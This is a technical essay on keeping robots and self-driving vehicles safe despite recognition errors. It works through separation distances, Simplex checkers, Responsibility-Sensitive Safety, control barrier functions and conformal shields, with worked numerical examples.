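
Wang, Wang and colleagues write in *Monitoring RAS operation*, a guide from the University of York, that such barriers take up space, cost money, make a workplace harder to rearrange and rule out close cooperation between people and robots.

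### Limits on force and pressure

*Power and force limiting* lets the robot touch people but keeps the contact gentle. The robot senses resistance through its motors, joints or a pressure-sensitive skin. Hoffmann (2022) explains in *Humanoid robots*, a lecture at the Czech Technical University in Prague, that the force of an impact depends on speed, contact area, the stiffness of the materials, the robot's effective mass and how the robot reacts.

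A rough model treats the body as a spring with stiffness $k$. If a robot of mass $m_R$ hits a body part of effective mass $m_H$ at speed $v$, the peak force is

$$F = v\sqrt{\mu k}, \quad \text{where } \mu = \frac{m_R\, m_H}{m_R + m_H}.$$

Suppose the body part has an effective mass of 40 kg and a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre, and the limit for a brief impact is 280 newtons. A light arm with an effective mass of 10 kg could move at up to 0.63 metres per second without exceeding that limit. A loaded warehouse robot of 300 kg would have to stay below 0.3 metres per second. At its normal speed of 1.5 metres per second, it would hit with about 1,400 newtons, five times the limit.

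Force limits also depend on where contact happens, because a face tolerates less force than a chest. A robot that cannot tell which part of a person it will touch has to use the strictest limit for any part within its reach. For the warehouse robot, that may include the head, since the worker is kneeling. The limits assume a blunt surface. A force of 10 newtons from a padded surface of 10 square centimetres is harmless, but the same force from a blade with a contact area of one square millimetre applies a thousand times the pressure.

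### How much distance the robot needs

The warehouse robot is too heavy to rely on gentle contact, so it has to stop before it reaches anyone. *Speed and separation monitoring* requires a robot to slow down or stop when a person comes closer than the *protective separation distance*. The formula for this distance comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robot arms that work alongside people, and is now part of ISO 10218:2025, the main standard for industrial robots:

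$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.$$

A warehouse robot falls under a different standard, ISO 3691-4, which covers driverless trucks, but the same arithmetic applies. Suppose the robot travels at 1.5 m/s and takes 0.3 seconds to react. It brakes at only 1.5 m/s² to keep its cartons from falling off, so it needs another second to stop.

| Term | What it covers | Warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|
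| $S_h$ | The person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s while it reacts and stops | 1.6 × 1.3 = 2.08 m |
| $S_r$ | The robot keeps moving while it reacts | 1.5 × 0.3 = 0.45 m |
| $S_s$ | The robot brakes | 0.75 m |
| $C$ | Part of the body, such as an outstretched arm, gets closer before the sensor detects the person | 0.85 m |
| $Z_d$ | The person's measured position is wrong | 0.10 m |
| $Z_r$ | The robot's own measured position is wrong | 0.05 m |
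| $S_p$ | Total | 4.28 m |

The rule "stop if a person is within two metres" is therefore inadequate for this robot, even with perfect recognition. The robot needs only 1.2 metres to react and stop, so the rule protects a worker who stays put with both arms in, but not one who gets up and walks towards the robot. With these figures, two metres is enough only if the robot travels at about 0.35 metres per second or less.

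The distance also shows how much floor space a slow or inaccurate sensor costs. If a person stands on an open floor, a robot at full speed has to stay out of a circle with a radius of $S_p$:

| Change to the robot | Distance | Floor it must avoid |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.28 m | 58 m² |
| Position of the person uncertain by 0.5 m instead of 0.1 m | 4.68 m | 69 m² |
| Reaction time of 0.8 s instead of 0.3 s | 5.83 m | 107 m² |
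| Speed of 0.5 m/s instead of 1.5 m/s | 2.25 m | 16 m² |

Every extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 31 centimetres to the distance needed between the person and the robot, because both are moving. A camera system that takes half a second longer to react than a laser scanner nearly doubles the floor space that must be kept clear, even if it never fails to detect anyone. Slowing down saves a lot of space, so it makes sense for the robot to reduce its speed in stages as someone approaches.

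Poor information about the robot itself also increases the separation distance required. In a case Hoffmann describes, the monitoring system used the position of a robot arm's base rather than of its moving parts. The engineers therefore had to add the arm's full reach of 0.8 metres to a separation distance of 1.17 metres, for a total of 1.97 metres.

Some engineers want to recover the lost space with zones that change size. Sharif (2026), in *Rethinking robotic safety*, argues that fixed cages have become a bottleneck and that software should expand or shrink a robot's safety zone according to how the people nearby are moving. Sharif co-founded 3Laws, a robot safety company, and so has a commercial interest in the idea. If the robot measures the kneeling worker's speed as zero and drops $S_h$, the distance falls from 4.28 metres to 2.20 metres. But this only works if the worker stays put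 for the next 1.3 seconds, so the robot depends on prediction again.

The York guide proposes replacing fixed barriers with an overhead camera and a neural network that draws boxes around the robot and the operator. Wang and colleagues repeated their camera calibration five times, found a spread of 5 centimetres, and enlarged the boxes by up to 15 centimetres to allow for it. This is a sensible way to estimate $Z_d$, but it doesn't protect a person the network misses, because there is no box to enlarge. The guide also suggests discarding detections with a confidence below 80%. If those scores were true probabilities, that threshold would be right only if a needless stop were four times as bad as hitting someone. The guide warns that the method is not certified for industrial use and should not be a robot's only safety system.

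### A simple checker beneath a cleverer system

A robot can use a learned detector and still keep the protection of a simple trigger. The main system classifies objects and plans the route, while an independent checker reacts to any occupied space in the robot's path. This is a version of the *Simplex architecture*, which engineers originally developed to test new controllers safely, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). The architecture combines a high-performance controller that nobody can fully verify, a simpler controller known to be safe, and a monitor that controls when to switch to the simpler one.

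*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to object detection in self-driving cars. The main system was Apollo 5.0, Baidu's driving software, which detects objects with neural networks. The checker used only geometry and readings from a LiDAR, a laser scanner with many beams at different angles.

They argue that avoiding a collision does not require classification. Let $O_1, \dots, O_M$ be the areas that obstacles occupy. A path avoids collisions if it stays outside the combined area $O_1 \cup \dots \cup O_M$, and labelling a woman as a vehicle does not change that area. The checker needs only the distance to each obstacle, within a known error, and the line on the road that the car must not cross. It may safely underestimate the distance, but not overestimate it by more than the allowed error. However, they take the obstacles' future positions as given, and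 a label can help to predict those because a person, unlike a pallet, may step sideways.

The checker works through each vertical column of LiDAR readings from the ground up and calculates the slope between neighbouring points. On a flat road the slope is close to zero, and on the back of a car it is close to 90 degrees. A change of more than 10 degrees marks an obstacle. Because this is plain geometry, the team could prove how tall an obstacle must be for the checker always to detect it at a distance $x$:

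$$\text{height} \geq kx + b,$$

where $k$ and $b$ depend on the sensor and the settings. The designers first choose the smallest obstacle that matters, and the formula gives the distance at which the checker is certain to detect it. Subtracting a safety margin leaves a distance $D$ in which to stop. With a deceleration of $a$ and a processing delay of $L$, the highest safe speed is

$$v_{max} = \sqrt{(aL)^2 + 2aD} - aL.$$

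In the team's simulation, the obstacle was the back of a car, 0.75 metres high, and the speed limit was 17.71 metres per second, or about 64 km/h. That implies a $D$ of about 21 metres, although the LiDAR had a range of 100 metres. The calculation assumed a delay of 0.01 seconds, but the slowest measured times for the checker's two parts add up to 0.048 seconds. Using the longer delay lowers the limit to 17.4 metres per second.

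If the checker detects an obstacle that is missing from the main system's list, and the car could hit it before stopping, the checker applies the brakes. Otherwise it leaves the main system in control.

Bansal and colleagues tested the checker's detection on 16 clear-weather scenes recorded by Waymo's cars. Of the labelled obstacles, 7,565 posed a risk of collision. An automatic comparison accepted the checker's detections of 7,402 of these, and the researchers examined the other 163 cases by hand. They attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and found that in the other 10 the checker had split one vehicle into two, so they counted no missed obstacles. This is a good result, but it cannot establish a low miss rate because many of the 7,565 must be the same few vehicles in successive frames.

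The researchers also ran 2,400 simulations with a vehicle in the car's path, at starting speeds from 5 to 40 metres per second. In a third of the runs, they deleted the vehicle from the main system's detections. Below the speed limit, the car with the checker had the same outcomes as a car that braked fully from the start. Above it, the car with the checker crashed more often.

The guarantee covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away and that are above the chosen height. A person lying in the road is much lower than 0.75 metres, so the checker would be certain to detect them only at a shorter distance, and the car would have to drive more slowly. The team estimates that haze cuts a LiDAR's range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth. In the simulated car, dense fog would reduce the range from 100 metres to one. The method needs at least one reading from the ground, but the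 lowest beam reaches the ground 3.9 metres away, so there would be no guarantee at any speed.

The checker also intervenes only when the main system has missed an obstacle. Bansal and colleagues include the Tempe crash in the survey of fatal collisions that motivates their design, but their checker might not have prevented it. Uber's system had the woman on its list of objects for more than five seconds, so the checker would probably have found nothing to correct. It would have to brake for any obstacle the car was about to hit, even one the main system had listed, to cover such a case.

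If a deer jumps into the road, hitting it may be better than swerving or braking into other traffic. The checker cannot compare these outcomes, so the researchers had it release the brakes once the main system detects the deer, even if the car then hits it.

### Making the checker less cautious

Later versions are designed to give up less speed for the same protection. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (Bansal, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) adapts the design to air taxis, which stop and hover instead of braking. The checker receives a continuously updated figure for how hard the vehicle can decelerate, instead of always assuming the worst case. The same change could help the warehouse robot. If it can brake at 3 m/s² when it isn't carrying cartons that could fall, its separation distance drops from 4.28 metres to about 3.1.

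In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) address needless stops. In simulation, they placed an obstacle in the next lane and made the main system miss it. The original checker could not tell which lane the obstacle was in, so it usually braked to a halt, and the car finished only 1 of its 10 runs. When the checker also received the main system's estimate of the lane boundaries, it could ease off the accelerator instead, and the car finished 7 of 10. Neither version had a collision. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the car crashed every time with the main system alone and stopped every time with either checker.

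The team lets the checker use a learned output, such as the lane estimate, only if that output is independent of the obstacle detector, meaning that neither feeds into the other. An error in obstacle detection then cannot reach the checker through the lane estimate. The checker also may not use anything that feeds into the obstacle detector, since one error could then disable both the detector and the checker.

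This is a good rule, but the experiment may not have satisfied it. The lane estimate and the obstacle detections came from one end-to-end driving model with the same camera and LiDAR inputs. Glare, or a fault in any network layers they share, could corrupt both at once. The proof assumes that the lane estimate is right when obstacle detection fails, and Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that if both are wrong, the risk is higher than with the original checker.

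A checker also needs the authority to overrule the main system. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a simulated drive in which animals crossed the road. A safety monitor requested braking, but the software weighed the request against other proposals and kept the original plan because it scored higher. The car braked later and still hit the animals. In another scene, a monitor for uncertainty could intervene only after three warnings in a row. That never happened, and the car hit a pedestrian. The paper presents a rival system, but its examples show an easy mistake to make when adding a checker to existing software.

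### Proving the rules safe and treating perception separately

The monitor that lost that vote used *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), a set of driving rules from the company Mobileye. RSS proves that a car will drive safely if its perception is right. This is nearly the opposite of Perception Simplex, which guards against obstacles that the main system missed.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, start from five rules of ordinary careful driving, such as not hitting anyone from behind and being careful where visibility is limited. They then turn the rules into mathematics. For a car at speed $v_r$ behind another at speed $v_f$, the minimum safe distance is

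$$d_{min} = v_r\rho + \frac{1}{2}a_{acc}\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\, a_{acc})^2}{2a_{min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_{max}},$$

or zero if the result is negative. Here $\rho$ is the rear car's response time, $a_{acc}$ is the most it might accelerate during that time, $a_{min}$ is the least it will then brake, and $a_{max}$ is the hardest the front car might brake. Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second, with a response time of half a second, a possible acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking of 5 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front one. The safe distance is then about 29 metres.

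The proof works by induction. When the distance becomes unsafe, the rear car has its response time to react, and then must brake at $a_{min}$ or harder until the distance is safe again or it has stopped. The formula leaves enough room for this, so the car gets from one safe moment to the next without a collision. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proved the rules for following and stopping with a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof.

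The result holds only if the front car brakes no harder than $a_{max}$. Setting that value to infinity would remove the assumption, but every car would then have to treat the one in front as if it were standing still, and the safe distance in the example would rise to 54 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors want regulators to choose such values, because choosing them means deciding how much risk to accept to keep traffic moving.

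The RSS paper assumes a perfect description of a car's surroundings when it covers how the car should choose its actions, and leaves sensing errors for later. One objection is that this only moves the problem, because RSS, like Weld and Etzioni's planner, does not protect a person missing from $\hat{s}$. In the discussion of *proveably safe self driving cars*, a LessWrong post that defends RSS, one participant suggests the more accurate name "provable safety modulo assumptions".

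Mobileye replies that perception errors and driving errors need different treatment. People will agree on whether there was a car in front, so engineers can count perception errors, and fewer is always better. But they may disagree about whether the self-driving car should have given way. A car that drove slowly enough to stop for any child who might run out between parked cars would be very safe but would block the street. Society therefore has to decide what risk is reasonable, and RSS makes that decision explicit.

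Mobileye uses two redundant perception subsystems, one with cameras and the other with radar and LiDAR. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aim for one fatality per billion hours of driving and say that about 100,000 hours of recorded data are enough to validate the sensing. Rough arithmetic shows how this could be enough. If each subsystem makes a dangerous error in one hour out of 30,000, and the errors are independent, both will err in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Testing each subsystem would take about 90,000 hours. But if 5% of the errors have a common cause, as in the earlier example of two person detectors, both will fail about once in 600,000 hours, more than a thousand times the target rate.

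Mobileye is right to separate the two problems, because this makes it much easier to find out after a crash what failed. But it does not make perception easier, and the two are hard to keep apart in practice. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) examines what happens to RSS when the road and the vehicle vary. It finds that allowing for the worst case can greatly restrict what a car may do, and that in some situations nobody can guarantee safety. In the example above, a wet road that halves the rear car's braking to 2.5 m/s², while the front car can still brake at 8 m/s², raises the safe distance from 29 metres to 73. The car therefore has to recognise how slippery the road is, or always drive as if it were wet.

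### Where protection without identification stops working

Keeping a distance cannot protect people from a robot that has to touch them. A care robot that lifts a patient out of bed also has to push with far more force than a robot arm is allowed to use on someone it bumps into. It therefore needs to recognise where the patient's arms are, whether the patient is slipping, and whether a cry means pain. A force limit still helps as a backstop, but any limit high enough for the lift also allows enough force to injure the patient.

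In other tasks the danger depends on what an object is. A kitchen robot can hand over a knife blade-first, or a hot pan, without exceeding any limit on speed or force. A robot that delivers the wrong medicine can kill the patient even if it moves gently. Designers can sometimes replace recognition with something simpler, such as a sheath that covers the blade whenever the robot carries the knife, a temperature sensor in the gripper, or a barcode on each medicine bottle. These measures work only for objects that somebody has prepared, and a barcode on the bottle does not stop the robot from giving the medicine to the wrong patient.

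Treating every object as a person can also make the work impossible. A warehouse robot that stays 4.28 metres away from everything cannot enter an aisle three metres wide or pick up a pallet. Slowing almost to a stop only reduces the distance to about 1.5 metres at the figures used above, because the formula assumes that the person is walking towards the robot. Designers therefore make exceptions, such as having the robot ignore surfaces that match the shelves on its map or shrink its protective zone when it docks. Each exception depends on recognising something. If the robot mistakes a worker leaning against a shelf for part of the shelf, the worker loses the protection that was supposed to work without identifying anyone.

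## Building recognition error into the safety constraint

If a robot's task makes recognition unavoidable, its safety constraint can still allow for mistakes. This approach starts from the rule about evidence, which permits an action only if it is safe in every state in $S(o)$, the set of states that the observation leaves reasonably possible. Designers need a way to calculate $S(o)$ while the robot is moving, and then to find an action that is safe in every state in the set. For a measured quantity such as distance, $S(o)$ can be the estimate plus or minus an error, but for a label it has to be a list of the labels that are still reasonably possible.

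### Control barrier functions

Suppose the warehouse robot is driving straight towards the kneeling worker, who stays put. Let $d$ be the distance between them in metres and $v$ the robot's speed. Ignoring its reaction time, a robot that brakes at 1.5 m/s² needs $v^2/3$ metres to stop, so

$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{3}$$

is the distance that would be left over if it braked now. The robot is safe as long as $h$ is at least zero.

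A function like this is a *control barrier function* if the robot always has some command available that keeps $h$ from dropping below zero. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the idea to a theorem from the 1940s, which says that a system stays safe if $h$ is never falling at the moment it equals zero. A robot that followed only this rule could drive at full speed until the last instant and then brake as hard as possible. The modern condition limits how fast $h$ may fall at every moment:

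$$\frac{dh}{dt} \geq -\gamma h.$$

Suppose the designers choose $\gamma = 1$ per second. At a steady 1.5 metres per second, $h$ falls by 1.5 metres every second, so the robot may keep its speed until $h$ is 1.5 metres, when it is 2.25 metres from the worker. After that the robot has to slow down, because the smaller $h$ gets, the more slowly it may fall. This keeps $h$ from dropping below zero.

A safety filter applies this condition by searching for the permitted command closest to the one the planner proposed. If the proposal is already permitted, the filter passes it on unchanged.

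### A margin for estimation error

The filter can only calculate $h$ from the robot's estimate of $d$. Suppose the camera overestimates that distance by half a metre. If the planner always drives as fast as the filter allows, the robot will hit the worker at about 0.7 metres per second, more than twice the speed at which a loaded robot could touch someone gently.

Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, introduced a version that allows for such errors. Ideally, the filter would check each command against every true state that could have produced the estimate. That is hard to do directly, so they check the command at the estimate $\hat{s}$ and demand a margin:

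$$\frac{dh}{dt} + \gamma h \geq \varepsilon\,(L_1 + L_2\,|u|),$$

with both terms on the left calculated at $\hat{s}$. Here $\varepsilon$ is the largest possible estimation error, $u$ is the command, and $L_1$ and $L_2$ describe how sensitive the condition is to a change in the state. A larger command needs a larger margin because a robot that is unsure of its state is also unsure what the command will do.

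When distance is the only uncertain quantity, the margin in the warehouse example is half a metre. The robot starts to slow down at an estimated 2.75 metres instead of 2.25. It then stops in time even if the estimate is half a metre too high, but half a metre earlier than necessary if the estimate is right.

Dean and colleagues tested the method on a simulated Segway that had to stay within a safe range of tilt. Software trained on 800 labelled images estimated the Segway's position and tilt from a fixed camera's view. The Segway left the safe range with an ordinary barrier function but stayed inside it when the margin was added. The largest error in the safe run was 0.201, slightly more than the 0.2 the filter allowed for, so the proof did not strictly cover that run.

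A large $\varepsilon$ can leave the filter with no command that meets the condition. Engineers often respond by adding a *slack variable*, which lets the filter break the condition slightly at a high penalty. The filter can then always find a command, but Dean and colleagues acknowledge that the command may not be safe.

A filter that checks every possible state may find no command that works in all of them. If a pillar stands directly ahead and the robot does not know whether it is slightly to the left or right of the pillar's centre, steering left is best in some of the possible states and steering right is best in others. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) reports this problem in filters that check the whole set, whereas filters that add a margin to a single estimate tended to allow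 collisions as the error grew. In simulated drone flights with a large error, 17.7% of flights with an ordinary barrier function ended unsafely, as did 15.7% with a self-adjusting margin. A filter that checked the whole set had no unsafe flights, but it took about 45 milliseconds per decision instead of half a millisecond, and 2% of its flights ran out of time.

Rober and colleagues assume the worst case for how the situation will develop without steering, but use the single estimate to judge the effect of steering. This lets the robot commit to one side of the pillar. They tested two versions of their filter, and neither had an unsafe flight. After choosing a command, one version can confirm that it is safe in every possible state. The other version is faster and replaces part of the calculation with a neural network, but lacks that guarantee. On a real four-legged robot whose position estimate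 drifted, the faster version avoided the obstacles in all ten runs, compared with seven of ten for an ordinary barrier function. Ten runs are too few to estimate its failure rate well.

All these proofs hold only if the error never exceeds the assumed limit, which is hard to guarantee with a camera. In one experiment in *VISION-SLS* (2026), a fixed limit covered 99.8% of the errors along a wheeled robot's route, so errors can exceed even a carefully chosen limit. *ATOM-CBF* (2025) addresses camera images unlike those in the training data, for which an error limit measured in advance may be far too small. A margin also does not protect a worker the robot fails to detect.

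### The conformal shield

When the uncertainty is about which of several situations the robot is in, designers can use *conformal prediction* to produce a list of possible states. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, combined it with a shield, which is a safety filter for a list of discrete actions. Their example is an aircraft that uses a camera to follow the centreline of a taxiway. The method has five steps:

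1. Build a shield for an aircraft with perfect perception. For each position and action, calculate the risk of reaching an unsafe state within a few steps, assuming the best possible choices afterwards. Permit the action if the risk is at most $\lambda$.
2. Collect labelled images that the neural network did not see in training. Give each image a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the network assigned to the true position. A high score means a bad mistake.
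3. Sort the scores and choose a cut-off so that a share $1-\alpha$ of them are at or below it. With 99 images and $\alpha = 0.05$, the cut-off is the 95th smallest score.
4. During operation, list every position whose score for the new image would be at or below the cut-off.
5. Look up the permitted actions for each position on the list, and allow only those that all the positions have in common.

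The list contains the true position with at least 95% probability. If the new image comes from the same source as the 99 calibration images, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 95% chance of being in the first 95. The method therefore does not need calibrated scores, though a worse network produces longer lists.

A taxiway with three positions shows what the shield does:

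| Position of the aircraft | Permitted actions |
|---|---|
| Left of the centreline | Steer right |
| On the centreline | Steer left, go straight, steer right |
| Right of the centreline | Steer left |

Suppose the cut-off is 0.9, so the list includes every position with a probability of at least 0.1. The network assigns a probability of 0.60 to "on the centreline", 0.35 to "left" and 0.05 to "right". A shield that used only the most probable position would permit all three actions, including steering left, which could take the aircraft off the taxiway if it is already left of the line. The conformal shield lists both "on the centreline" and "left", so it permits only steering right.

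In fog, the network might give the three positions 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. All three are then on the list, and they have no action in common. Scarbro and colleagues call this a *stuck state*.

### How much the shield guarantees

For an aircraft with perfect perception, Scarbro and colleagues prove that the probability of reaching an unsafe state within $n$ steps is at most

$$1 - (1-\lambda)^n,$$

provided that the aircraft starts in a safe state and never gets stuck. With $\lambda = 0.001$ and $n = 100$, the limit is about 9.5%. A robot that makes ten decisions a second would use up those 100 steps in ten seconds. To guarantee fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours this way, it would need a $\lambda$ of about $3 \times 10^{-11}$. Most systems will do better than the limit, but Scarbro and colleagues give an example that reaches it exactly, so nobody can improve it without assuming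 more about the system.

With imperfect perception, the guarantee is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract says that the shield results in "local safety", meaning that each permitted action is probably safe at the moment the aircraft takes it. In the body of the paper, this is a goal: the researchers would like to show that a permitted action has a risk of at most $\lambda$ with probability $1-\alpha$. They explain that this would follow if the calibration images had the same distribution as the images the shielded aircraft sees. In practice they don't, so the researchers leave the proof to future work, along with any limit on the risk over a whole journey.

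Even a proof that covered each single step would leave a lot of risk over a whole journey. If each list has a 5% chance of omitting the true position, and the omissions are independent, the chance of at least one omission in 30 steps is 79%. If the chance per list is 0.5%, the chance over 30 steps is 14%. Not every omission leads to an accident, because the permitted actions may happen to be safe.

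For the taxiing experiment, the team placed a small wheeled robot at random positions on a simulated taxiway, collected 5,500 images and set aside 15% of them for calibration. The network had to distinguish 15 combinations of position and heading. They then measured how often the network produced each list and used these frequencies to calculate what would happen over journeys of up to 30 steps.

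With conformal lists, the aircraft was generally less likely to leave the taxiway or turn too far than with an ordinary shield, which relied on the network's best guess. With 95% lists, it seldom got stuck and completed more journeys than with the ordinary shield. With 99% and 99.5% lists, it failed less often but got stuck so often that it completed fewer. Some of the improvement in safety therefore came from the aircraft getting stuck early in the simulation, before it could fail, rather than from better choices.

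The settings for $\lambda$ were also loose, between 0.1 and 0.3. Even at 0.1 with perfect perception, the theorem would only guarantee that the risk over 30 steps is at most 96%. The evidence for the shield therefore comes from the calculated results rather than the theorem.

### Acting on the most dangerous possible state

A robot can avoid getting stuck if it can rank the possible states by danger and then acts as if the most dangerous one were true. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) used this approach for cars that follow a lane and keep their distance from the vehicle ahead.

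Their method builds on *perception contracts*, which specify, for each true state, the range of outputs the perception software may produce. The controller has to be safe for every output in that range. The true state is unknown while the car is driving, so the researchers reverse the contract. Given an output, such as "the next car is 20 metres away", a second neural network produces a set of true states that could explain it. The car selects the riskiest state in the set and gives it to the ordinary controller. If the set ranges from 14 to 22 metres, the controller brakes as if the distance were 14 metres.

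They prove that the car stays safe if the set always contains the true state and if any action that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one. The second condition makes sense for distance, because braking hard enough for a gap of 14 metres is also hard enough for 22. It makes less sense for steering. They suggest measuring risk by distance from the centre of the lane, but cars near the left and right edges need to steer in opposite directions.

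The team tested 54 simulated scenarios across three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers. When the controllers received the true state, every scenario ended safely. With camera-based perception, 45 ended in a collision or with the car leaving its lane, including all those with fog and rain. This substitution test shows that the 45 were recognition failures. The correction kept the car safe in 33 of them, or 73%. On average, these corrected runs took 2.8% longer than runs with perfect perception.

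Miao and colleagues checked the logs of the other 12 and found that the true state had sometimes been outside the predicted set. Choosing the riskiest state in the set does not help if the set leaves out the real danger. On separate test data, the set contained the true state only 91.2% of the time.

The controller also mattered. Nine of the 12 failures involved the same steering controller and none involved the simplest one, although all three controllers used the same perception software and correction. A more error-tolerant controller can apparently avoid failure despite some errors that the correction misses.

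### Uncertainty about what a person will do

A robot may know exactly where a person is but not what they will do next. If it allows for everything the person could do, it may freeze, as robots do in dense crowds.

A *belief-space safety filter* adjusts its caution to what the robot has learned about the person. Hu (2026), in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, gives the example of a self-driving car approaching someone crossing the road, either on foot or on a Segway. In the simulation, a pedestrian can cross at up to 2 metres per second and a Segway rider at up to 8. The car estimates the probability of each and updates its estimates as the person moves. Once the probability of "Segway" drops below 20%, the filter stops preparing for a Segway's movements, which gives the car more room to drive. The filter also accounts for the fact that the car will learn more in the next few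 seconds.

In 1,000 simulated encounters with an adversarial person, this filter kept the car safe in 94.3% and completed the task in 99.8%. A filter that did not learn about the person had a safety rate of 77.7% and a completion rate of 37.6%. However, the adversary learned to exploit a weakness by moving ambiguously, so that the car could not tell in time whether it was dealing with a pedestrian or a Segway.

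Hu then measured how much the filter depends on correct inference. In 475 of 20,000 simulated encounters, the person did something the filter had ruled out, and 338 of these (71%) ended unsafely, compared with about 0.5% of the others.

Hu defines a *trusted inference region*, the set of starting situations in which a separate classifier predicts that the car's inferences will be right. The car uses the permissive filter only if the encounter starts inside this region. Otherwise it hands control to the driver or switches to a more cautious filter. In another 20,000 encounters, all starting inside the region, 107 had unsafe outcomes, down from 438. This raised the safety rate Hu could certify with conformal prediction from 97.34% to 99.21%. The classifier rejected about 4.7% of starting situations. Reaching the same safety rate by making the filter more cautious everywhere would have meant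 rejecting far more.

The approach depends on the classifier noticing when inference will go wrong. Inference had failed in 101 of the 107 remaining unsafe cases, so the classifier missed most of them. The certificate also applies only to encounters with that simulated adversary. Hu acknowledges this but argues that a less aggressive person would usually be no more dangerous. That argument seems reasonable for deliberate attacks, but a child who runs after a ball might do something the adversary never tried.

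Hu suggests that the analysis could also help to verify filters that work on the internal states of learned world models.

### When the robot's actions change what it sees

Conformal lists, like calibrated scores, are reliable only when conditions are similar to those in which the designers collected their data. The robot's own behaviour can change those conditions, even if the warehouse stays the same.

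Suppose the taxiing aircraft's lists contain the true position 98% of the time near the centreline but only 80% of the time near the edge. If one calibration image in six comes from near the edge, the average is 95%. If gusts and cautious steering leave the aircraft near the edge half the time, the average falls to 89%, even though the camera and the network haven't changed.

Scarbro and colleagues suggest running the shielded aircraft in simulation, collecting new calibration images, recalibrating and repeating the process. They have not shown that this works. Each recalibration changes the shield, which changes where the aircraft goes and which images it collects. Hu's certificate likewise assumes that the car's actions do not change the distribution of encounters, and Hu points to newer conformal prediction methods designed to work without this assumption.

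Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, instead estimate how often the perception software gives each answer in each true state. One such rate would be how often it reports "clear" when a worker is in the aisle. This rate stays the same if the robot starts entering occupied aisles more or less often. Because the data are limited, Scarbro and Mangal use a range for each rate instead of a single number.

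Applied to the warehouse, the numbers from their worked example look like this. The robot starts with a probability of between 0.4 and 0.6 that the aisle is clear. Its software reports "clear" 70% to 90% of the time when the aisle is clear, and 20% to 40% of the time when a worker is there. After one report of "clear", the lowest probability consistent with these ranges is

$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.7}{0.4 \times 0.7 + 0.6 \times 0.4} \approx 0.54,$$

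and the highest is about 0.87. The shield uses the lower figure. If the designers require a probability of at least 0.99 before the robot may drive on, it has to wait for more evidence.

After ten reports of "clear" in a row, even the lower figure would be 99.4%, but only if the reports were independent. To allow for a worker the camera keeps missing for the same reason, the designers would have to treat "a hidden worker" as a separate state with its own miss rate.

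The ranges also give limited protection against a change in the miss rate. They narrow as the designers collect more data, but taking more photographs in clear weather does not make fog on the day of use less likely.

Scarbro and Mangal tested their approach in four simulated tasks and report that it and its variants were safer than existing shields. The version with a full guarantee was too slow for the largest tasks. A faster version, which samples possible beliefs instead of covering them all, does not have the same guarantee.

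### Groups that an average can hide

Even with perfectly matched data, a conformal guarantee, like calibration, holds only on average. If 2% of the images show kneeling workers, the robot's lists can omit the true state in all of those and still include it 95% of the time overall.

Designers can calibrate separately for each group they are worried about. Scarbro and Mangal's method similarly estimates error rates for each state, so a state with little data gets a wide range. If the designers have only 30 images of kneeling workers and the detector misses none of them, the kind of 95% confidence interval this method uses still includes miss rates of up to 12%. With 3,000 images and no misses, the upper limit falls to about 0.1%. The robot therefore stays cautious around kneeling workers until somebody has collected enough evidence. This works only if the designers thought to make kneeling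 a separate state.

Barrier functions have the same weakness if engineers base the error limit on an average. Dean and colleagues point out that machine learning research usually focuses on average error, whereas their proof needs a limit that holds in every state. They derive how many training images designers need close to each state, and the number is higher where the safety condition tolerates less error. Collecting the same number of images everywhere would waste effort in easy situations and leave too few in dangerous ones.

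### When no action is permitted

The more states a robot takes into account, the fewer actions are safe in all of them, and requiring higher confidence means taking more states into account. If the designers have too few calibration images for the error rate they want, conformal prediction can guarantee that rate only by listing every state, which may leave the shield no action it can permit.

Better perception reduces the problem but may not remove it. Scarbro and colleagues construct an example in which a shield leads a system with perfect perception into a stuck state almost every time. Each action looks acceptable when the system takes it, but the system then reaches a state with no acceptable action. They suggest that designers calculate before deployment how often this will happen, and then change $\lambda$ or make the shield look further ahead. In one of their examples, either change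 made the stuck states unreachable.

They also suggest treating a stuck state as a warning that the system should stop operating autonomously, for example by halting or handing control to a person. Their simulation ends as soon as the aircraft gets stuck, but a real aircraft would still be rolling. Designers therefore shouldn't count a stuck state as safe until they have checked that the robot can stop, or that someone can take over, in the remaining time and space.

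## Safety rules that rest on a learned world model

Barrier functions and shields need somebody to specify which states are unsafe. This is fairly easy for collisions, where a state is unsafe if some distance is too small. It is much harder for a care robot carrying a mug of hot tea, because whether the tea spills depends on how full the mug is, how fast the robot tilts it and which way the tea is already moving. Whether the tea scalds someone depends on its temperature, which an ordinary camera can't measure. Similarly, the weight at which a paper bag tears depends on how damp the bag is. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, give other examples, such as toppling an object indirectly or putting something heavy on a fragile surface.

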